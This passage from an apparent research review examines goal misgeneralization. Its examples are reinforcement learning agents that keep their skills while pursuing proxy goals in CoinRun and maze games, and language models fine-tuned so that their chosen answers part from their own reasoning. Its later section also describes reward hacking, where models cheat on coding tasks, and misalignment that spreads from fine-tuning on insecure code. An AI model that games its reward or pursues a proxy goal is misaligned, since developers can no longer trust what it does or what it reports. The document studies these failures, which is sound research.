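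*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that cutting objects out of their backgrounds before classifying them also improved accuracy on CounterAnimal and several similar tests. Two features of the experiment probably inflate the gain. One method of choosing which object to cut out used the correct label, which a deployed system wouldn't have, and one method of removing the background also enlarged the object to fill the frame.

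The accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs is smaller in larger models. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest of the three. Better data also helped. The gap for ViT-L/14 was only 9.4 points when it was trained on DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered dataset. More data alone made little difference, since ViT-L/14 had a gap of 17.6 points when trained on LAION-400M, which is a fifth of the size of LAION-2B.

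Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of model size as greater robustness to shortcuts, but general skill could explain much of it. Across the 21 CLIP models they list, accuracies on the easy and hard photographs correlate at 0.98, and each additional point on the easy group comes with about 1.6 points on the hard group. The gap therefore narrows as models get better at recognizing animals on any background. A model could have a small gap because it no longer uses the background, or because it tells jaguars from cheetahs so well that the background rarely changes its answer.

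## Game-playing agents that stay competent and pursue the wrong goal

A reinforcement learning agent can master thousands of new game levels, and even handle conditions outside its training range, while pursuing the wrong goal. In simple mazes, the goals an agent trained on predict well what it will pursue in new situations.

### Four games

Langosco and colleagues built their demonstrations from Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates every level. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen and typically trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers then changed one thing about each game and tested the agents without further training. The results were consistent across several random seeds.

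| Game | Training levels | Changed test levels | Skill that survived | Goal the behavior suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Getting past enemies and obstacles | Move right |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Finding a way through new mazes | Reach the upper right corner |
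| Maze with colored objects | A yellow diagonal line is in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line are in random places | Finding a way through new mazes | Reach the yellow object |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Navigating, collecting keys and opening chests | Collect as many keys as possible |

In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. To allow for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues also measured how often agents missed an invisible misplaced coin. The agents missed a visible one somewhat less often, so the sight of the coin may have attracted them a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and a different training algorithm, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

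"Move right" is still a guess about what the agents learned. They might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level, although a test with a wall they could pass through supported "move right".

The cheese maze has the same ambiguity between an object and its usual place. In the maze with colored objects, location doesn't help, so the agent has to choose between color and shape. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Training didn't indicate which feature mattered, so whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the agent was meant to collect lines.

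In the last game, each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns reward. Keys are scarce in training, so looking for more of them is a good strategy. In the test levels half of the keys are useless, but the agent made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Unlike reaching the end in CoinRun, collecting keys didn't perfectly match the intended goal even in training. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because keys gave the agent more frequent signs of progress.

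### What these games show about robustness

Procgen's designers wanted a benchmark that agents couldn't beat by memorizing levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000, so their agents had ample opportunity to learn general skills.

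Procgen tests generalization on new levels from the same generator as the training levels. This is an in-distribution test, so success on it isn't evidence of robustness to natural distribution shift. For CoinRun, the test also contains no situations that distinguish pursuing the coin from heading to the end of the level, because the standard game always puts the coin at the end.

The demonstrations show that an agent can perform excellently on new levels from the training distribution and still have the wrong goal. They don't show whether agents that do better under natural shift are more or less likely to have the right goal, because Langosco and colleagues tested no natural shifts and chose a few settings in which they expected the goal to go wrong. Shah and colleagues likewise note that they designed many of their own examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide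 little evidence about how often it happens in practice.

One of those examples shows how an agent's skill can lead it into a distinguishing situation. In a grid game, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point each time a monster hits it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. They then let it play for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. A less skilled agent would have taken longer to destroy the monsters, so its preference for shields would have done less harm.

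### Telling a misdirected agent from a broken one

To separate goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Under the "agent" explanation, the path is an attempt to reach some goal R. Under the "device" explanation, it results from a fixed rule d that links each observation to an action. Since nobody knows in advance which goal or rule to consider, they average over all of them:

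p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here η is the weight each goal or rule gets before anyone sees the path. If the agent earns little reward but p_agent is higher than p_device on average, the behavior counts as goal misgeneralization.

The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid. Any accessible square could be the goal, and the "agent" explanation allowed for some random steps on the way there. The "device" rules could use only the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. In the table, a lower number means the explanation makes the path more probable.

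| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random after the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The difference of 15.9 means that the path to the wrong place is about 8 million times as probable under the "agent" explanation as under the "device" explanation. The wandering path is more probable under the "device" explanation, but by a much smaller margin. The method therefore separates purposeful failure from aimless failure. However, it gives the path to the wrong place and the fully successful path the same probability of coming from an agent, so someone still has to check the reward to find out whether the goal is the right one.

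These numbers come from paths that Langosco and colleagues wrote programs to generate, not from the agents that played CoinRun or the other games. They therefore already knew the correct classification for each of the four kinds of path. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose. The evidence of competence is simpler for the trained agents, because an agent that dodges enemies all the way to the end of a level is clearly not moving at random.

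### A robust agent with a misleading partner

The agent that follows its partner between colored spheres is better evidence on robustness, because its developers tested it outside its training range. Google DeepMind researchers built it to learn from demonstrations. It gains a point for each sphere it visits in the right order and loses one for a wrong sphere. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right 1 time in 12, so copying a partner that knows the order avoids a lot of trial and error. The partner sometimes disappears during training, which teaches the agent to remember the route.

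*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) trained an agent with automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of situations as the agent improves. It then tested the agent in worlds with terrain and obstacles up to about 20% beyond the training range. The agent handled most of them well. When both the terrain and the obstacles became very difficult, it could still follow its partner but no longer remembered the route afterward. Its usual game had five spheres, but it also coped with four and with the simplest six-sphere routes.

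The agent tolerated noise in its partner's movements, even though it had never trained with a noisy partner. It could work out and remember the correct route with up to 30% noise, and could still follow the partner at 50%.

But when the partner demonstrated a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the partner left. When Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent scored far worse than a random policy.

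The developers' successful tests varied the terrain, the obstacles, the number of spheres and how well the partner moved. In all of them the partner was trying to visit the spheres in the right order, so following it was still the right strategy, even when noise made that harder. The tests therefore couldn't distinguish an agent that had learned to follow its partner from one that had learned to visit the spheres in the right order. All the shifts were deliberate changes to a simulator, so this isn't a direct test of natural shift, but it shows that an agent can be robust well beyond its training range and still pursue the wrong goal.

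The developers wanted an agent that imitates, but the reward depended only on the order of the spheres, and they regard following the partner here as a failure. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) classify the behavior as "objective misgeneralisation" and attribute it to training with only near-perfect partners. They suggest adding partners that make mistakes or have different goals, so that the agent learns whom to copy.

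Automatic domain randomization made the agent robust, but it may also have kept the agent dependent on its partner. Without it, in a small, empty world with four spheres, a similar agent first learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order of the spheres by experimenting on its own. Bhoopchand and colleagues measure this progression with a score that is near 0 for an independent agent, near 0.75 for one that only follows and near 1 for one that follows and remembers. Automatic domain randomization kept the score between 0.75 and 0.85 by making the tasks harder whenever the agent improved, so the agent always had a reason to rely on its partner. This evidence is only suggestive, because the independent agent might also have followed a misleading partner if it had met one.

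### Predicting goals from training history

If skill in new levels doesn't reveal an agent's goal, the goals it has already trained on might, and Brown and Young used those. Their agents moved through randomly generated mazes to reach an object with a particular color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Some agents trained on one object, and others then trained on a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. This produced 298 agents with different training histories.

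Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added one new color and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for about 8.2 million episodes across all agents.

They first checked whether the agents' choices were coherent. For each agent, they gave every object a score V, as in chess ratings, and estimated the probability that the agent would choose object A over object B as

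1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An agent should choose an object with a 200-point lead 76% of the time. The scores work only if the agent's choices are roughly consistent, because no set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. This is striking because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects in training.

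The agents chose coherently but ignored most objects, and the average object scored below the option of reaching neither. When an agent reaches neither object, we can't tell from the scores whether it was unable to reach one or not inclined to. Agents whose training goals had more distinct features pursued more objects.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds as well as crosses. When the two training goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less strongly. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross preferred red even more after the second stage, but it preferred crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

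Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients, which simulates training using ten numbers per agent instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In a simplified version, each feature has a value that starts at zero, and an object's value is the sum of its color and shape values. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed target, say 2, and splits the increase equally between its two features.

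After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 1. A red cross is then already worth 1 because of its color, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. The agent now values red at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. If it had trained only on the red cross, red and cross would each be worth 1. The simplified model therefore explains why the preference for the diamond persists, why the preference for red is stronger and why the preference for the cross is weaker. Reversing the two stages would swap the values of diamond and cross. If the two goals shared no features, the order would make no difference, and Brown and Young found no strong effect of order in such cases.

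The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. In symbols, an object with features φ has value φ·Sw, where w contains the agent's ten numbers and S describes how features are learned. Training on a goal g changes w from w₀ to approximately

w₀ + [(1/τ − φ_g·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g.

The expression in round brackets is how far the goal's value falls short of its target of 1/τ. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value, 57 numbers in all, to the choices of the whole population of agents. They also fitted simpler versions that used less of the training history. The table shows how often each version identified the object an agent preferred, again excluding near-ties.

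| Training history used | Counting all episodes | Counting only episodes that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Every stage, ignoring order | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

Knowing about the earlier stage helped a lot, but knowing the order of the stages added less than a point. So order has real effects in particular cases but matters little for most predictions.

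These percentages describe agents whose choices were also used to fit the model, so they could overstate how well it predicts. But when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories, the model's average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Guessing all outcomes with equal probability gave an error of 0.368. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training had an error of 0.185 on agents with two stages, about half the error from guessing.

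Training history thus predicted the agents' preferences without any robustness score. But Brown and Young didn't test whether a robustness score could also predict those preferences, so their results can't show that history is the better predictor. Their model also needs data on the behavior of many similar agents in distinguishing situations, so a developer with one large system and no such data on similar systems couldn't fit it. The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training and one random seed per agent.

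### Shape, color and chance

Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than color did, but Langosco and colleagues' agent usually chose the object with the familiar color. Differences between particular features explain part of this disagreement. In Brown and Young's experiments, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. The overall preference for shape is therefore an average over these objects, and a different set of objects might reverse it.

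Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the maze with the yellow gem and found that shrinking the image for the agent made line objects invisible about 50% of the time and gems about 20% of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for yellow may therefore have arisen because it couldn't see the line.

They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and navigated the maze just as well. Many agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, while others preferred the gem.

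Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to how computers store color. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. If it uses the green channel, a green line looks much like its old goal, and an apparent preference for lines may be a preference for green. To test this, they measured how strongly each agent preferred a green line to a red one. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

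Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never see such a case.

Agents with the same training history and equal maze-solving skill can learn to use different color channels because of their random seeds. This limits how well any model like Brown and Young's can predict an individual agent's goal. Their general findings are more reliable than their examples of single agents, because averaging over many training histories evens out some of the randomness from seeds. But they used only one seed for each history, so nobody can tell how much of the model's remaining error is due to chance.

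## Training changes that improve robustness, and whether they fix the goal

Training on more varied situations tends to make an agent more skilled, but in experiments so far it has corrected the agent's goal only when some of those situations penalized pursuing the proxy goal. A small share of such situations can be enough, but the share needed varies widely between games. In image classifiers, researchers have changed which features a network relies on without making it more robust.

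### Moving the coin and the cheese

In the basic CoinRun experiment, agents trained on 100,000 varied levels with the coin always at the end ignored the coin when it was moved elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different fractions of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher fractions reduced it further. Every agent trained on varied layouts, so layout variety alone wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

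They plotted two failure rates for these agents. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. In a goal failure, it reached the end without getting the coin. The plot comes close to directly testing whether robustness and the right goal go together, because it measures the two failures separately for the same agents as their training changes.

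However, they measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and goal failures on levels with randomly placed coins. The capability score is therefore in-distribution. A test of robustness would have counted deaths and stuck agents under another shift, such as unfamiliar enemies or backgrounds.

The experiment also changed the one feature of the levels that reveals whether an agent learned the proxy. Agents that trained with some randomly placed coins had already seen the test condition. Their improvement shows that they learned from rare examples, but it doesn't show whether a training change aimed at general robustness would have helped.

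In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner during training, and varied the size of that region. At test, the cheese could be anywhere. Agents trained with a larger region did better at test, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

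One possible reason is that going to the corner first reduced the agent's reward very little. If the region is a square three cells wide, the cheese is away from the exact corner in eight out of nine levels. But each step of delay reduced the reward by only 0.1%, so an agent that took four extra steps by going to the corner first would lose about 0.4%.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares of distinguishing levels, in three grid worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games. In each, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. The researchers trained agents on ordinary levels mixed with between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels, then tested them on distinguishing levels. One training method, domain randomization, samples levels from a fixed mixture. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels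 at which this method produced agents that pursued the intended goal.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is in the corner | The cheese is in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese is on the dish | The cheese and dish are in separate random places | 1% |
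| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents earned less reward on distinguishing levels but kept their skill. They still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they often reached the corner or the dish. In keys and chests, the researchers counted the keys the mouse carried. It could open at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that it was collecting them for their own sake.

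These checks measure skill and goal in the same agents, though not under a natural shift. In the two cheese worlds, agents scored high on ordinary levels regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in training, so a developer who saw only those scores couldn't have told which agents had learned to find the cheese.

In the keys-and-chests environment, agents trained only on distinguishing levels did worse on the ordinary levels, which have few keys and many chests and were missing from their training. A change that corrects the goal can therefore reduce skill elsewhere if it narrows the range of training levels.

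### Searching for levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theory supports training that minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. Nobody can search every level for the worst case, so they tested two approximate methods.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) stores up to 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it samples new levels from the same mixture that domain randomization uses, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret. In other rounds, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. If the agent ignores the cheese on a rare level, PLR can train it on that level repeatedly.

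The second method, ACCEL, does the same but also makes small random edits to levels the agent has just trained on. It stores the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments with cheese, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting position, but it couldn't move the cheese or the dish. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

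Both methods still depend on finding some distinguishing levels. With the settings used in the cheese worlds, PLR would examine roughly 3 million new levels during training. If 0.1% of those were distinguishing, it would find about 3,000, enough to fill most of its store, but if only 0.001% were, it would find about 30.

In the corner world, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, a share at which domain randomization failed. Some worked at lower shares. The best method was ACCEL when the researchers gave it the exact maximum return for each level. It resisted goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested. When they also let its edits move the cheese freely, it could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

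Developers of real systems rarely know the best possible return, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it because their worlds are small. For a level of keys and chests, their program compared 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect them. They also tested a more practical estimate, which subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there.

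That estimate is too low if the agent has never found a good solution. Suppose a mouse could earn nearly 3 points by opening three chests but has always earned 1. Its true regret is nearly 2, but its estimated regret is 0, so the estimate gives no reason to keep the level.

With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization on keys and chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance, and the method selected those levels no more often than ordinary sampling would have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility hurt it by letting the biased estimates distort training more than they did with PLR.

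The researchers also tested one agent from each training setup in the corner world on 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with more advanced methods generally succeeded at more positions, but some agents still failed at particular positions. An average over random levels could easily hide such a failure.

Another form of worst-case training, which selected levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, didn't produce skilled agents even on ordinary levels. In the corner world, usually about 80% of the levels in its store were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem because regret is zero on unsolvable levels.

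### Why 2% was enough in one game and 10% in another

The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share of randomly placed coins between zero and 2%, so a share below 2% might also have been enough for CoinRun agents to learn to pursue the coin. The tasks also differ. A CoinRun agent usually passes near the coin on its way to the end, so a small change in behavior may be enough to collect it, whereas the cheese in a maze can be in the opposite direction from the corner.

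Small details can shift the threshold even within one game. In the dish world, the agent's input is a stack of grids, each showing where one kind of thing is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included six copies of the dish grid and only one of the cheese grid, which made the dish easier to learn about. With one copy of each, domain randomization was fairly resistant to goal misgeneralization even at small shares. Adding copies of the dish grid made it much more susceptible, although the reward and the information available to the agent were the same.

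Training time also mattered. The 1% threshold in the dish world comes from agents trained for 200 million steps. With longer training, domain randomization gradually stopped producing goal misgeneralization at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

In another experiment, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Domain randomization did badly at every region size. Regret-based methods sometimes produced agents that could find the cheese anywhere in the maze, so an agent can learn the intended goal from a narrower range of examples than it later encounters. Neither 2% nor 10% is a safe threshold for another system, because the share of distinguishing levels an agent needs depends on what it learns easily and how much reward it loses by following the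 proxy.

### Shape, texture and corrupted images

Image classifiers allow a similar experiment on features instead of goals. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Training on photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings made networks rely more on shape and made them more robust to blur, noise and other corruptions. Many researchers concluded that the greater reliance on shape caused the improvement in robustness.

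Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained networks on 20 ImageNet categories, using six sets of training images. Some sets included edge maps, which keep the outlines of objects in a photograph but remove their texture. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs, and all were about 87% accurate on new ones, so differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain the results.

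To measure what the networks relied on, the researchers used 100 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The table shows how often each network's answer matched the shape or the texture, and its average accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption.

| Training images | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
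|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Photographs in painting styles | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Edge maps in painting styles | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then photographs in painting styles | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Blends of photographs and styled edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made a network choose the shape four times as often as training on photographs alone, but its accuracy on corrupted images was slightly lower. The most robust network chose the shape in only 22 cases. Across all six networks, the correlation between the number of shape answers and accuracy on corrupted images is about −0.04. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the painting styles improved robustness by making the training images more varied, and that greater reliance on shape was a byproduct.

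They also found that an ordinary network trained on photographs had already learned useful features but gave them little weight in its answers. Using blurred images to adjust only the parameters that rescale the network's internal signals raised its accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. The same kind of adjustment with images in painting styles raised the number of answers based on shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. The adjustment used the same kind of images as the test, so it isn't a way to prepare for an unknown shift.

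Later work supports the view that relying on shape and being robust are separate. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 networks with the same design but different training. Networks that relied more on shape were less accurate on images similar to the training data. On other tests, including corrupted images and sketches, the relationship often differed between networks trained on adversarial examples and the rest. None of the biases they measured, including shape, explained generalization as a whole. They argue that earlier studies found links partly because they compared networks of different designs or used only one kind of test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the premise that these networks favor texture in the first place.

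This evidence applies to goals only by analogy, but it shows that one training change can improve two measures without either improvement causing the other. If a new training method made agents both more robust and more likely to pursue the intended goal, researchers would still need an experiment like Mummadi and colleagues' to find out whether one improvement caused the other.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

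Developers could have an agent ask for help when its situation seems unfamiliar, instead of correcting its goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of each level, and an expert agent with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, letting the expert choose its next action whenever it asked for help.

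With the first set of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, for instance when even its most likely action had a low probability. This always did better than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, and most requests came at the wall at the end, where the coin had been in training. By the time the agent was uncertain, it had usually missed the coin.

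The researchers next trained two versions of a detector to flag observations unlike those from training. One used the screen image, and the other used the agent's internal representation of that image, taken from a late layer of its network. Both did better than the methods based on uncertain actions, though the version using the screen image was only barely better.

However, asking for help at random moments did about as well as the detectors and much better than the methods based on uncertain actions. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert could help before the agent had passed the coin.

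To test how much better an agent could do, two more systems were trained to decide when to ask for help, directly on the test levels. A developer facing an unknown shift couldn't train this way. Both systems did far better than random requests. The one given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second system tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

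Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin at all. If so, no method using this representation could detect that the coin had moved. The evidence is indirect, because the system might have ignored a weak signal about the coin once it had learned to use ledges, and seeing the coin may have attracted Langosco and colleagues' agents a little.

Moving the coin changes only a few pixels and doesn't make the end of the level harder to reach. An agent can therefore handle the new level confidently, and a general test for unfamiliar images can miss the one change that matters for its goal.

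### Robustness and goals in the same agents

A limited search found no study that measures both robustness to natural shift and choice of goal in the same agents. Brown and Young recorded which object their agents chose and whether they failed to reach either one, but those failures could have causes other than a loss of skill, and the mazes involved no natural shift.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a single training change can reduce both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization. It studies agents that propose their own targets and then judge whether they can reach them. The reasoning is that an agent with fewer false beliefs about what it can reach would plan better and choose fewer bad targets. This is plausible for targets that the agent misjudges, but an agent can be right that it can reach a proxy goal,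 as with a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level, and many proxy goals are like this.

A joint study would also have to avoid counting a loss of skill as a wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. The agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the learned policy suited only that layout, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The work presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like capability misgeneralization.

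CoinRun would be convenient for such a study. Researchers could train many agents with a share of randomly placed coins near the threshold, where some agents might learn to pursue the coin and others might not. They could then measure each agent's skill on levels with unfamiliar backgrounds and enemies but the coin still at the end, and separately measure how often the agent collects a coin placed elsewhere. Those shifts would still be artificial, but a correlation between the two scores would be the first direct evidence that robustness predicts which goal an agent has learned.

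## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

A language model can behave well on many kinds of ordinary prompts and still misbehave when the task changes, or when a prompt resembles bad examples from its training. Researchers have produced both failures by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning can also make good behavior carry over to other kinds of tasks. When Anthropic trained a model to give users thoughtful advice in chat, the model also behaved better in tasks where it acted on its own.

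Rewording a question for a language model is roughly like changing the camera for an image classifier, because the input changes but the right behavior stays the same. Moving from chat to work with software tools, such as reading and sending a company's email, is a bigger change because the model can now take actions it could only describe before. Two models that behave identically in chat may therefore act very differently with tools.

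### Sorting the experiments

Few experiments on language models show goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, since many start from a flawed reward or from bad examples.

| What the model trains on | Feedback in training | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Math questions whose right answer is always option A | Correct | Goal misgeneralization |
| Coding tasks that the model can pass by cheating | Flawed, because cheating earns reward | Reward hacking |
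| Code with security holes | Bad, because the examples themselves show bad behavior | Emergent misalignment |
| Harmless answers in chat, with no tasks that use tools | Correct for chat, missing for tools | Close to goal misgeneralization |

The chat-only case is a borderline example of goal misgeneralization. Correct feedback on chats doesn't specify what a model should do with tools, so its behavior with tools may come from another part of its training, which may have been flawed.

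Experiments with flawed rewards or bad examples can show whether ordinary tests detect misbehavior that a model already has, which a developer needs to know before deployment, but they can't show how often correct training produces a wrong goal.

### Needless questions

In an early example, Shah and colleagues used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They put ten worked examples in its prompt rather than fine-tuning it. Each was a conversation about an expression with exactly two unknown variables, such as j + o − 6. The model had to ask the user for each unknown value and then give the result.

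Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked needless questions, although the prompt had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. Shah and colleagues describe the proxy goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, which were already a distribution shift. But the intended goal, like the proxy, requires at least one question for these expressions, so they couldn't reveal the proxy. Only an expression without unknowns distinguishes the two goals.

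### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced goal misgeneralization through training. They turned grade-school math problems into 1,266 four-option multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training set, the right answer was always option A, while a control version shuffled the options. They then used reinforcement learning to train ten open models with up to 14 billion parameters, rewarding them for choosing the right option in the required format. The reward didn't depend on the models' written reasoning.

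Option A was correct every time, so this reward had no flaw, despite the paper's title. A model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A, which is the kind of ambiguity Friedl and colleagues define. Mishra and colleagues then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

After the control training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 67% and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it scored about 26%, close to chance, and chose A 99% of the time. On new problems where the correct answer was still always at A, it would have scored almost perfectly.

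Larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy under the same reward and rarely used the shortcut. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a Llama model with 8 billion parameters dropped from 82% to 31% accuracy and chose A 94% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy before this training isn't enough to predict whether it will adopt the shortcut.

Many of the wrong answers came from models that could still do the math. The researchers used a program to check whether the final number in each model's written reasoning was right, and a second language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned correctly but chose a wrong option on 29% of questions by the first measure and 43% by the second. It got about 74% of all questions wrong, so its reasoning was right in roughly 39% to 58% of its errors.

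The size of this effect depends heavily on the measure. For the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the two measures gave 19% and 66%. The judging model flagged mismatches in 31% of answers from the smallest Gemma model after control training, so some of the mismatches it counts must be ordinary slips or the judging model's own errors.

Written reasoning may also become a less reliable sign of skill. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

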